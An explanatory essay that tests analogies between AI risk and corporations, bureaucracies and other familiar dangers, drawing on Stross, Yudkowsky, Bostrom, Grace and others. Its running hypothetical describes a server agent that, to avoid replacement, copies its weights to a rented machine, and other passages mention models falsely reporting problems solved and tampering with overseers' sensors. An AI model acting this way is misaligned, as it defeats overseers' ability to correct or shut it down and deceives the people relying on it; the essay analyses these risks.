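# Comparing AI risk to familiar problems: corporations, bureaucracies, capitalism, nuclear weapons and ordinary technology

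## How to test a comparison between AI and a familiar danger

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, up to the death of most people or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Writers often explain it through something their readers already know, such as a corporation, a bureaucracy, capitalism, the atomic bomb or electricity. Here, *recasting* means treating AI risk as an instance of a problem people already know, and the *familiar case* is the known thing. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI. Some analogies are alarming and others are reassuring, and people have drawn policies from both kinds.

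A system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. For example, a customer-service model is misaligned in a small way if it learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers their problem is solved. A *superintelligence* is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The gravest warnings are that a misaligned superintelligence would resist correction and outmatch the people trying to correct it.

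But "AI risk" also covers a terrorist who gets help from a perfectly obedient model, and a comparison that suits one of these dangers may be useless for the other. So the first step is to specify the *threat model*, an account of who or what causes a harm, with what aims and abilities, by what route, and what would stop it. For example, suppose a company puts an AI agent (a model that works through tasks on its own, using software tools) in charge of its servers. In training, the agent developed a tendency to keep its own processes running. It can read internal mail and move files. It learns that engineers plan to replace it, and copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a rented machine elsewhere. A block on large outgoing transfers would prevent the copying.

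### Explaining, predicting and justifying

A comparison can explain an idea, predict what will happen or justify a policy. Prediction requires a closer likeness than explanation, and justifying a policy requires a closer one still, as the example of infectious disease shows.

Suppose someone compares AI to a virus to explain why early action matters. The comparison needs only one shared property, which is that both can grow faster than the response to them. A listener who lived through COVID-19 will understand this at once. Now suppose the speaker predicts that an escaped AI will spread until it is everywhere. The comparison supports that prediction only if the causes match, which means that whatever drives the spread of a virus, and whatever slows it, such as immunity, must have a counterpart in AI.

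A comparison needs still more support when it is used to justify a policy, because policies work only in certain circumstances. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim describes the circumstances that disease control relies on. Pathogens attack bodies, which have had eons to adapt to them, while AI can do damage through computer networks, courts, markets and infrastructure that nobody built to withstand it. Biologists have standards for handling dangerous biological agents and tend to follow them, partly because their own safety is at stake. Public agencies collect reports of outbreaks. When Manheim wrote, AI had no real equivalent of any of these protections. In the discussion below the post, he accepts the remark that COVID-19 taught people to intervene early against exponential growth, but strongly opposes the claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

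*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the logical form of such arguments, with cigarettes as the example. Cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI may do more harm than good too. So governments should regulate AI. In symbols:

B ⇒ C
A ~ B
therefore A ⇒ C

The sign ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways". Nearly all the difficulty is in judging this similarity, because what is relevant depends on C. If C is only that governments may intervene, a shared potential for harm could be enough. If C is a sales tax and an age limit, AI would also have to be sold in shops that can check customers' ages.

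### Six features of advanced AI

Arguments about AI risk lean on a fairly small set of properties. Six of them matter for every comparison with a familiar case.

**Speed** is how fast a system works relative to people. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on its page for *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, gives an output of 62.2 tokens per second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so:

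62.2 × 0.75 × 60 ≈ 2,800 words per minute

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 71 tokens per second, writes about 3,200 words a minute. Fable 5.1 writes some 70 times faster than a person who types 40 words a minute and never stops to think. That ratio overstates the model's advantage, because much of what a current model writes is working notes, and typing is not what makes human writing slow. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a project that published a scenario of rapid AI progress, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. By that measure, Fable 5.1 writes a little under five times as fast as a person thinks.

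**Copyability** means that people, or the system itself, can duplicate a trained AI exactly, at the cost of the computers that run it. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait for years of training. A company that wants a second copy of a model needs only more *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI. How many copies does a given amount buy? In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Artificial Analysis describes a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents and counts how many of them a machine can serve at once without any becoming too slow. For its GB300 system, running the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chipmaker NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip at a target speed of 30 tokens per second. One rack holds 72 chips:

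57.5 × 72 = 4,140 agents

That is as many agents in one cabinet as a large factory has workers, and each agent writes more than 1,300 words a minute while writing. The figure per megawatt is 61,400, counting the power the chips draw but not cooling or networking. Forkast reported 91,507 in August 2026 for a slower target of 20 tokens per second.

These numbers are for an efficient model, and the strongest models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chipmakers ship through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The wide range shows how rough such estimates are. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if developers improve models by letting them compute longer over each answer, each copy needs more hardware, so fewer can run at once.

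**Absence of human staff** means that an AI system can act without people who might refuse, leak, delay or reinterpret an order. For example, a director who wants to falsify the accounts needs a willing accountant, unless software keeps the books and complies with the request.

**Room for improvement** is how much better the thing can get, and how soon, before it reaches a limit. Human brains have stayed about the same size throughout recorded history. For AI, Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and its *Data Insights* report that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. These trends show that AI has not been close to a limit, though they don't show where that limit is.

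**Unchosen aims** are goals that a system acquires in training without anyone intending them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has drawn a contrast with Google Maps, for which someone decided what the program should do and wrote the code. A language model's behavior instead comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. More than one set of aims can lead to high scores. For example, a model that people reward for answers they like may learn to aim for correct answers or for pleasing ones.

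**Physical footprint** is the material that an activity needs, such as chips or uranium, which others can find, count or withhold. The largest AI data centers are too big to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. But a finished model is a file, and one rack can run thousands of copies of a good one. The footprint is therefore large if the threat model involves training a frontier model, and small if it only involves running a stolen one.

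### The test in four steps

1. State the threat model.
2. Break it into links, and find which links depend on which of the six features.
3. Check whether the familiar case has those features.
4. Where it lacks them, ask whether the conclusion survives once they change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, examined corporations in a similar way, against a list of properties of advanced agents. A trivial case is better for practice. People sometimes say that AI is like the pocket calculator, which alarmed teachers and did sums better than anyone, but never got out of control. The threat model for this test is the server agent described above, which goes on to make copies of itself and improve.

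| Link in the threat model | Features it depends on | Does a calculator have them? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acquires an aim that nobody intended | Unchosen aims | No. Engineers specified every operation |
| It acts on the aim without help | Absence of human staff | No. It sits idle until a person presses a key |
| It spreads before anyone reacts | Speed, copyability, a small footprint | In part. It is fast and small, but a factory has to build each one |
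| It gets better at evading people | Room for improvement | No. Its sums are already right |

If a calculator had an aim of its own and could make more calculators, half a century of harmless calculators would be no evidence about that machine. The earlier ones were harmless because they lacked those features, and the reassuring conclusion depended on leaving those features out of the comparison.

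The result is different for another threat model. Suppose the worry is that pupils who hand their essays to a model never learn to write. The links are now these: the machine gives a good answer at once, it is cheap enough for every pupil to have one, and pupils skip the practice. None of them depends on unchosen aims or on the absence of staff. Calculators share these features, so what happened to mental arithmetic after schools allowed them is real but imperfect evidence about what will happen to essays.

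Asking whether AI is "really" like a calculator makes little sense, because a difference counts against a comparison only if the point someone is making depends on it. A commenter named Steve made this objection to David Manheim's post on biorisk, which had found the differences between AI and pathogens more compelling than the similarities. Steve asked whether the differences between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the similarities. The two men are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy, but probably not in one about films. Manheim answered that people do make sweeping comparisons in practice, and that a general warning is the right response to them. Both can be right, because people can use comparisons carelessly even if Steve has described the correct way to judge them.

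### Two standard errors

The first error is to put AI in a familiar category and then expect it to share the traits of typical members, even though AI is not typical. One example is "AI is software, and engineers know how to fix software." Engineers can fix ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, because a person wrote the faulty line and another person can find it. A trained language model is also software, but it has no such line, so the expectation doesn't apply to it. The same error can make AI seem more alarming. An AI that helps chemists could count as "weapons technology" because some of the information it provides is useful for weapons. A chemistry textbook would count for the same reason, so the label doesn't show that the AI is as dangerous as a typical weapon.

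The second error concerns the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate. Humanity has survived every new technology that people feared, which is comforting if AI belongs in that class, but the record is grim for arrivals of a more capable group among a less capable one. Both classes are easy to defend, so people on each side of an argument can pick the one that gives the answer they want. People call this exchange "reference class tennis". Anyone who wants to avoid it has to collect all the relevant cases before looking at how they turned out, or explain which features make one class the better match. Giving that explanation means returning to the four steps.

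### Barnett's case against analogies, and the reply

Matthew Barnett accuses people who debate AI risk of this kind of selection. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he collects ten comparisons by well-known figures, including Stuart Russell's to a superior alien species, Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear war and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. He argues that they establish almost nothing about how real AIs will behave, yet give the audience the impression that somebody has a specific and credible model of that behavior.

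Cotra, one of the ten authors, elsewhere in the same interview likened training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but can tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why it should be a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would be equally valid. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-treated creature can turn on the people who raised it, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to do so, which is what the argument is about.

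Barnett also criticizes a more technical comparison, between AI training and human evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans now use contraception. Many writers take this as a precedent for an AI that is trained toward one goal and pursues another in new surroundings. Barnett cites Quintin Pope's objection that such a precedent requires one trained system to behave differently when it meets new inputs. People learn throughout their lives, so ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs on different data, and it is no surprise that they differ. Barnett would rather compare AI training with learning within one human lifetime, and sees no good reason to give the evolutionary comparison priority.

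Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new concept or serve as one case among many for a base rate, provided the cases are not chosen selectively. For other purposes, Barnett wants direct arguments about how AI systems work. Barnett also describes an expected future in which AIs develop within human society and learn from human data, people inspect and select them, and regulation tightens as their effects grow. Barnett calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but acknowledges that it is a picture and not an argument.

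Manheim's reply criticizes that extrapolation. It comes with no explicit mechanism or concrete predictions, so it rests on informal judgment, which is full of metaphor. The word "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, since it assumes that the straight path is the safer guess. Manheim calls the result "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and considers it worse than an open analogy, whose basis everyone can at least see and dispute. Steve goes further in the biorisk thread, arguing that nobody can think or communicate without analogy. Someone who is told that AI runs on computer chips will understand it through other things that run on chips, which will help them in some ways and mislead them in others.

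The reply is a good argument against banning analogies, though Barnett did not quite propose a ban. It is a much weaker argument for treating analogies as evidence. People cannot think about a new thing without comparing it to old ones, which explains where their guesses come from, but those guesses still need checking. Chris Leong, another commenter, more usefully suggested putting a rival analogy beside your own and saying where between the two you think AI lies.

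A hand-reared chimpanzee is dangerous because rearing leaves its inherited drives in place, whereas a retriever is mostly safe because breeders changed the drives themselves over many generations. Comparing the two raises the question of whether training an AI is more like rearing or breeding. Training changes the system's dispositions, as breeding does, but it selects on behavior that the trainers can see, and a system with the wrong aims may behave well while they are looking. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments on AI systems rather than more facts about animals.

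## Corporations as an example of superhuman intelligence

Some writers think corporations are a better precedent for AI than any animal, and that they are already misaligned superintelligences. Corporations can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner. They pursue profit, which can conflict with human welfare, as it did when tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes. They also outlive their members, so replacing the chief executive does not stop them. People fear that AI will be roughly like this, a powerful agent with the wrong goal that nobody can easily switch off.

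Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has observed that people who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. Some want to control corporations much more tightly or abolish them. Others conclude from the wealth corporations have created that misaligned AI would be tolerable too, an argument the researcher Katja Grace has developed more carefully. Miles is most interested in people who hope to learn from how society restrains companies. All of these groups assume that a corporation is intelligent in the way a superintelligent AI would be.

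### Stross's "slow AI" and Naughton's columns

The idea was in circulation by 2013, when the blog Quiet Babylon published *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. (The singularity is a hypothetical moment when self-improving AI transforms the world.) The best-known version is a talk that the science fiction writer Charles Stross gave in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. In the published text, *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) dates the arrival of AI to between 1553 and 1844. He is referring to the "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". 1844 is the year the British Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee.

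Stross compares companies to the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up the solar system's metal to do it. Whatever a company sells, it needs revenue to survive, much as a mammal needs to breathe. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals need the same means, such as money, and so behave alike. Companies usually earn revenue by selling their products, but sometimes they use lobbying or bribery to get laws that protect it. Stross's main example is the car. He describes carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as one system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents, as a side effect of selling cars.

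An audience member asked Stross whether he meant the comparison literally, and he answered, "Almost literally." He compared a company to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Stross sees little difference between software that follows the rules and people who do.

Stross therefore favours regulation, though he is gloomy about it. Regulation gave cars seat belts and crumple zones, but an industry can capture its regulator, especially if the only people who understand the technology are the industry's former employees. Laws also come late. The EU's rule on website cookie notices arrived in 2011, and Stross thinks it would have been useful in 1993 or 1996. He admits that he does not know how to regulate new technologies, but he asks for effective oversight of Facebook, particularly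 the algorithms that choose what its users see.

Stross adds that the law would cope even worse with "true AIs that evolve too fast" for it. Readers could easily miss this. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summed up the talk as "don't worry about AI", because corporations are already the runaway machine. That summary fits the half of the talk in which Stross dismisses the singularity as a religion in disguise and sees little sign of self-directed AI coming soon, but it omits his warning about what companies will do with machine learning. Companies have since put AI agents to work, which weakens his reason for setting self-directed AI aside.

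John Naughton makes the comparison in his Observer column *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*. He begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultra-intelligent" machine that would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Naughton writes that history already shows what living under such machines is like, because corporations have existed since about 1600. In another column, on AI researcher Stuart Russell's BBC lectures, he calls corporations "definitely super-intelligent" because the combined IQ of their staff far exceeds that of ordinary people. His example is Facebook, where a senior executive wrote in 2016 that connecting people justified even the company's "questionable contact importing practices". That column ends without proposing a remedy.

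Two of Naughton's supporting claims are weak. He says that corporations live much longer than people, but by Stross's figures the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, which is shorter than most careers. His other claim relies on adding IQ scores together. Ten people who each score 100 can do more work than one person, but they do not reason like someone who scores 1,000.

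### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to be far smarter than people. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds and far outperforms any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

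Of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk. But they fall short of it, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than today's human groups. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity before Einstein did would probably have failed.

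It is unclear how much a company loses by lacking speed. In a lecture on Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that calculators have been extremely fast for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent. He also doubts that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success. He may be right, since both jobs involve waiting for other people. His argument is less reassuring about a contest, where the side that thinks faster can change its plan several times before the other side has answered.

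Miles makes the point with two terms from computer networking. *Throughput* is how much work a system gets through in a given time, and *latency* is how long a single item takes. A hard disk sent by post can have higher throughput than a slow internet connection, but its latency is far worse because no data arrives until the disk is delivered. Companies also combine high throughput with high latency. A thousand employees can process a huge number of insurance claims in a week, but a decision that has to pass from one person to the next takes at least as long as each of them needs to deal with it in turn. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why companies can be controlled, because it sometimes gives even governments time to react.

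### Aircraft design and chess

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains why a company can be superhuman at one task and ordinary at another. An airliner's design can be split into parts, so one team can work on the wings and another on the landing gear, as long as they agree on how the parts meet. Boeing can therefore design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone.

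Choosing a move in Go can't be split up like this, because the value of a stone in one corner depends on the rest of the board. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, before computers had beaten the best players. It could find the strongest player on its staff and let that person play. It probably could not play much better than that person, and so would lose to the world champion.

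Something close to this experiment took place in chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose each move by vote. They had about a day per move, an online forum for sharing analysis, and four young experts to recommend moves. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

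The crowd played far better than its average member could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. But the crowd played well largely by following its best analysts, especially the 15-year-old Irina Krush, and tens of thousands of extra voters did not make it better than the strongest individual player in the world. The test was imperfect because Kasparov could also read the crowd's forum.

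Yudkowsky thinks a company's overall strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and he applies two demanding standards to it. A system is *epistemically efficient* if people cannot predictably improve on its estimates. Stock prices come close to this, but companies do not. When a company does something stupid, its share price often falls, which means outsiders have seen the mistake. A system is *instrumentally efficient* if people cannot find a better way to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. Companies fail this standard too, since one person, such as the company's smartest employee, can often see a better strategy than the company's own.

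Companies also don't pursue profit as single-mindedly as the comparison requires. An executive may pass up a crime that would profit the company, such as having a rival's chief executive murdered, because the executive would risk prison while the shareholders got much of the benefit. Companies have to deal with governments, competitors and trading partners that think as fast as they do. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being killed for its goals, and its employees can refuse orders or leak them.

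### How much better is the best of many ideas?

Some tasks that nobody can divide can still be repeated. A company that needs a new strategy can ask every employee for one and pick the best. Miles built a simple model of this. He treats the quality of one person's idea as a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If *n* people each contribute one independent idea, the expected score of the best is

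100 + 20 × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is how far the largest of *n* draws lies above the mean, on average, measured in standard deviations.

| People asked | *m*(*n*) | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 188 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

Miles quotes lower scores in his video, such as 135 for a thousand people. These fit a standard deviation of about 11 better than the 20 he states, but returns diminish with either value. Going from 1,000 people to 100,000 adds only 1.2 standard deviations, and *m*(*n*) cannot exceed √(2 ln *n*), which grows very slowly.

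A mind whose *average* idea scored 188 would typically match the best idea from 100,000 people and would sometimes beat it. This illustrates the difference between collective superintelligence, which adds people and so takes more draws from the same curve, and quality superintelligence, which moves the whole curve to the right.

Real companies do worse than the table, because colleagues tend to think alike. Suppose that any two employees' ideas have a correlation of 0.5. The gain from asking around then shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71:

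3.24 × 0.71 ≈ 2.3

A thousand like-minded people therefore do slightly worse than a hundred independent ones.

Managers also have to recognize the best idea. If their errors in rating ideas are as large as the real differences between ideas, the same factor of 0.71 applies, and the idea they pick from a thousand will average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even if the ideas are independent. The loss may be greatest among the most original ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with the help of a move that a commentator at first took for a mistake. Miles doubts that a company playing Go would ever make that move, because even if an employee suggested it, the people in charge would probably turn it down.

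### When the members are AI

Miles left companies that use AI out of his comparison to keep it simple. Stross did mention that companies were automating their work. If AI agents replace most of a company's staff, it may keep its legal form and logo, but it differs from an ordinary company on all six features.

| Feature | A company of people | A team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No decision is faster than the people who make it | Agents can work several times faster than people think |
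| Copyability | Hiring and training take months or years | A trained copy starts at once if there is compute for it |
| Absence of human staff | People carry out the orders | Agents can carry out most steps alone |
| Room for improvement | The staff remain human | A better model can improve every member at once |
| Unchosen aims | The profit motive is public knowledge | Training may produce aims that nobody knows about |
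| Physical footprint | Offices, staff and bank accounts | Files and computers, which can be rented |

Adding more agents does not necessarily produce better ideas, because copies of one model share the same training and may think more alike than colleagues do. If their ideas had a correlation of 0.9, the best of a thousand would be only about one standard deviation above the mean. An AI developer can overcome this limit by training a better model, which raises the average quality of every copy's ideas. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could also grow as a single large mind, avoiding what people lose when they put their thoughts into words for one another.

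The best-documented case from 2026 of a large team of AI agents working together is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s. Formalizing it means writing it out so completely that a computer program, in this case Lean, can check every step. People expected this to take years. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* that dozens of agents running its model Claude did it in 11 days, from August 7 to August 17. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of the main community library of formal mathematics.

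They coordinated through a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, says it organizes mathematical statements into a single tree, linked by Lean proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which, so agents and people can work on different branches at the same time. An agent that uses someone else's theorem needs to know exactly what the theorem states, but doesn't have to read the proof or meet with whoever wrote it.

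By one measure, the agents wasted little work. The final proof uses 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved, so less than 3% went unused. This measure excludes failed attempts and time spent on abandoned proofs, so the total work lost to coordination was higher.

Formal proof is nearly ideal work for a large team. It divides into parts, as aircraft design does, and the proof checker Lean accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, so recognizing good work is almost no problem. People still have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend. Ordinary software has no equally strict check, and large teams of agents have produced huge programs whose parts fit together poorly when nobody organized the work well enough.

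In biology, checking is slower still. Suppose 1,000 agents spend 20 hours searching DNA databases for new enzymes. If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person, that is 20,000 hours of work, which would take one researcher ten years. But the search would produce only a list of candidates. Finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work, which more agents cannot speed up by reading faster.

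People chose the Fermat agents' goal and built their platform, and mathematicians had already found the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI teams can do collective work at a speed no company of people could match. It does not test whether AI has better original ideas than people, since the main ideas were already in print.

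### "Corporations are the real danger"

Some people conclude from the comparison that worrying about superintelligence distracts from the harm corporations already do. The writer Ted Chiang has made a related criticism of capitalism as a whole.

People who compare AI to corporations are right that companies matter, because companies build most of the strongest AI systems. A company that needs revenue decides what to train a model for, how long to test it and when to release it. Stross's account of the web shows what can go wrong. Websites came to depend on advertising, so companies built algorithms to hold people's attention, and the algorithms promoted threats and outrage because people look at such material. The algorithms did this without having plans of their own. If the threat is a company that releases a harmful product because it is profitable, then governments are right to target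 the company, and they can use existing tools such as audits and liability.

Companies also gain or lose from what the public believes about AI. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the large AI companies fear their competition and may have found a story that would let them stop fighting each other and win protection from China. This suspicion is reasonable, since industries have often shaped their own regulation. But a self-interested warning can still be true. A drug manufacturer may welcome strict safety tests because smaller rivals cannot afford them, but untested drugs are still dangerous.

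Yudkowsky calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. The word is harsh on someone who only wants to discuss corporate power, but his logic is right, because the harm that companies do is no evidence that AI is safe. If anything, corporate misconduct adds to the danger from AI, since a company that cuts corners is more likely to release a misaligned system.

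If a public laboratory with no shareholders had trained the server agent that learned to keep its own processes running, there would be no profit motive, but the agent would still have an aim that nobody chose and could still copy itself to a rented machine. If haste caused the fault, a builder under less commercial pressure might have caught it, and stricter rules for companies would help. But a change of owner would not fix the fault if careful people with plenty of time would also have missed it.

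## Does the record of corporations refute the argument for AI catastrophe?

If corporations are already superhuman agents with the wrong goals, then humanity has survived such agents for centuries. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses this as a reason to doubt that AI will bring catastrophe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something about as bad.) In a *reductio ad absurdum*, Grace applies the usual case for AI catastrophe to corporations and reaches a conclusion that hardly anyone believes. The economist Robin Hanson has repeatedly made a similar point, according to a blog post by Matthias Benkard.

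### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace assembled the usual case for AI catastrophe from many conversations with people who worry about AI. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case has three steps.

| Step | The claim about AI | The same claim about corporations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful | Corporations pursue goals, because it pays |
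| II | Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe | A corporation that only maximizes revenue will in time do terrible harm to get it |
| III | Systems with bad goals will take control of the future, suddenly or by degrees | Corporations are more capable than any person, so they will take control of the future |

Some of the reasons supporting the argument about AI don't apply to corporations. One reason to expect bad goals in AI is that training tends to produce goals other than the intended ones, and nobody trains a corporation in that sense. Grace admits that a couple of the reasons don't carry over but thinks the argument can do without them. She seems to be right about step II. The usual case also includes the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to control everything, so a goal that people chose deliberately could end just as badly. The difference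 in training matters more for step III, because a regulator can guess what a company will try next from knowing that it seeks profit, and may have no such clue about a trained AI.

A company's need for living customers is not a reason to reject step II for corporations. Customers are only its means of getting revenue, and if it could raise revenue without them, the goal of maximizing revenue would give it no reason to keep them alive. People are protected because companies can't do without them, which is a point about step III.

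It is also possible to accept the conclusion. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a discussion of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects that some people who are terrified of AI will say corporations scare them almost as much. The bare record does not prove them wrong. Counting from 1844, the later of Stross's two dates, companies have been around for 182 years. Suppose you knew nothing about companies except that they had not destroyed the world in that time. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for this kind of ignorance, gives the chance of surviving another century as

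(182 + 1) / (182 + 100 + 1) ≈ 0.65

That leaves a 35% chance of catastrophe, far more than almost anyone believes. People think the risk is lower than the formula implies because they know something about why companies stay under control, and Grace's argument depends on those reasons.

### What Grace asks for

Grace considers three explanations for why corporations have not destroyed the world. They consist of people, so other people can rein them in to some extent. They may not be smart enough, or they may not be coherent enough. She does not dispute any of these, but she says that anyone who relies on one must include it in the argument about AI, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

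Let *G* mean that something pursues goals, *B* that the goals are bad, *S* that it is smarter than any one person, and *D* that disaster is likely. The short argument claims that for anything at all,

*G* and *B* and *S* ⇒ *D*

If corporations have the first three properties without the fourth, the claim is false. A defender can repair it by adding a condition *F* that corporations fail to meet:

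*G* and *B* and *S* and *F* ⇒ *D*

The defender then has to say what *F* is, show that it leads to disaster, and show that advanced AI will have it, rather than just say that AI is "obviously different" from a company.

Coherence is the least familiar candidate for *F*. An agent is coherent if all its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Grace imagines an incoherent agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences run in a circle. Companies are incoherent in a similar way when the sales department promises something that the engineers have decided not to build. A perfectly coherent agent would take every opportunity that served its goal, including alarming ones.

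Many people expect advanced AI to become more coherent over time, because an agent that notices a contradiction in its preferences has a reason to remove it. Grace is less sure, because an attempted fix can fail. Someone with circular preferences among fruits might notice the problem and decide to like oranges exactly as much as pears, but the preferences would still be circular. She can imagine a world full of AI systems that act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would plan and forecast but not invent a way to manipulate everyone's brain, because nobody designed them to behave like that.

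She also doubts that being smarter than a person brings much power. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. An AI a little smarter than von Neumann would need a similar amount of help. It would matter far more if AI systems did as much thinking as a whole civilization, but Grace says the usual argument for catastrophe includes no estimate of how much thinking they will do.

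She still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she sees no good argument that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### Jenner and Treutlein's repair

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) give the most direct answer in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that developers will keep building stronger AI systems until some can overpower everyone. They do not try to show that an AI slightly smarter than one person could do this.

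Their reason is that people want things that are very hard to get, such as an end to all disease, and competition makes easier goals harder. Suppose a party uses AI to place its election advertisements. It may not need a dangerous system to win the first time, but once the other party also uses AI, winning becomes harder. Jenner and Treutlein add that, almost by definition, a system that reliably does what all of humanity cannot must find methods that people have not found. Many of those methods would involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

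One reply to Grace is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each contains a small part of the human population, its employees only partly share its goals, and it loses a lot to poor coordination. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000. Epoch AI estimates that there will be 33 to 171 million AI agents in 2027, which is 16 to 81 times as many. That is at most about 2% of the world's population, and the agents would work for many different owners, but chipmakers can add to the total much faster than Walmart can hire.

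This repairs step III by replacing "smarter than any person" with "more powerful than humanity". No corporation has ever been more powerful than humanity, so the record of corporations no longer contradicts the step. The repair is fair, but the new condition is much harder to establish. A defender now has to show that AI will exceed the combined ability of people, who will have AI tools of their own. One enormous system could do this, or many systems acting together, but in the second case the defender must also explain why they would avoid the coordination costs that hold companies back.

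It must also happen before people learn to control such systems. Engineers usually make a technology safe by releasing it, watching for faults and fixing them. Jenner and Treutlein think this method will quite likely fail too soon with AI, because training rewards results that look good to people. They borrow the example of an AI that tampers with the sensors its overseers rely on, so that everything appears fine and the overseers don't know there is a fault to fix.

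Jenner and Treutlein believe that any task big enough to make the world permanently safe from AI, such as stopping everyone else from building a dangerous system, would also be hard enough to give an AI strong reasons to seize power along the way. They say this part of the case rests on "fuzzy intuitions" and not on numbers.

### Governments are a less comforting sample

Grace's comparison leaves out governments, the most powerful human organizations. Some readers of her essay have objected to this, and the objection is a good one. If the worry is about the strongest AI systems, the natural comparison is with the strongest organizations, and the United States and China are each far more powerful than any company.

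The record of governments is much worse. They built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large share of humanity, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to using theirs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Advice to a planet where nobody had ever formed a group larger than a family would be bad if it covered companies like Walmart but omitted governments like the Soviet Union's.

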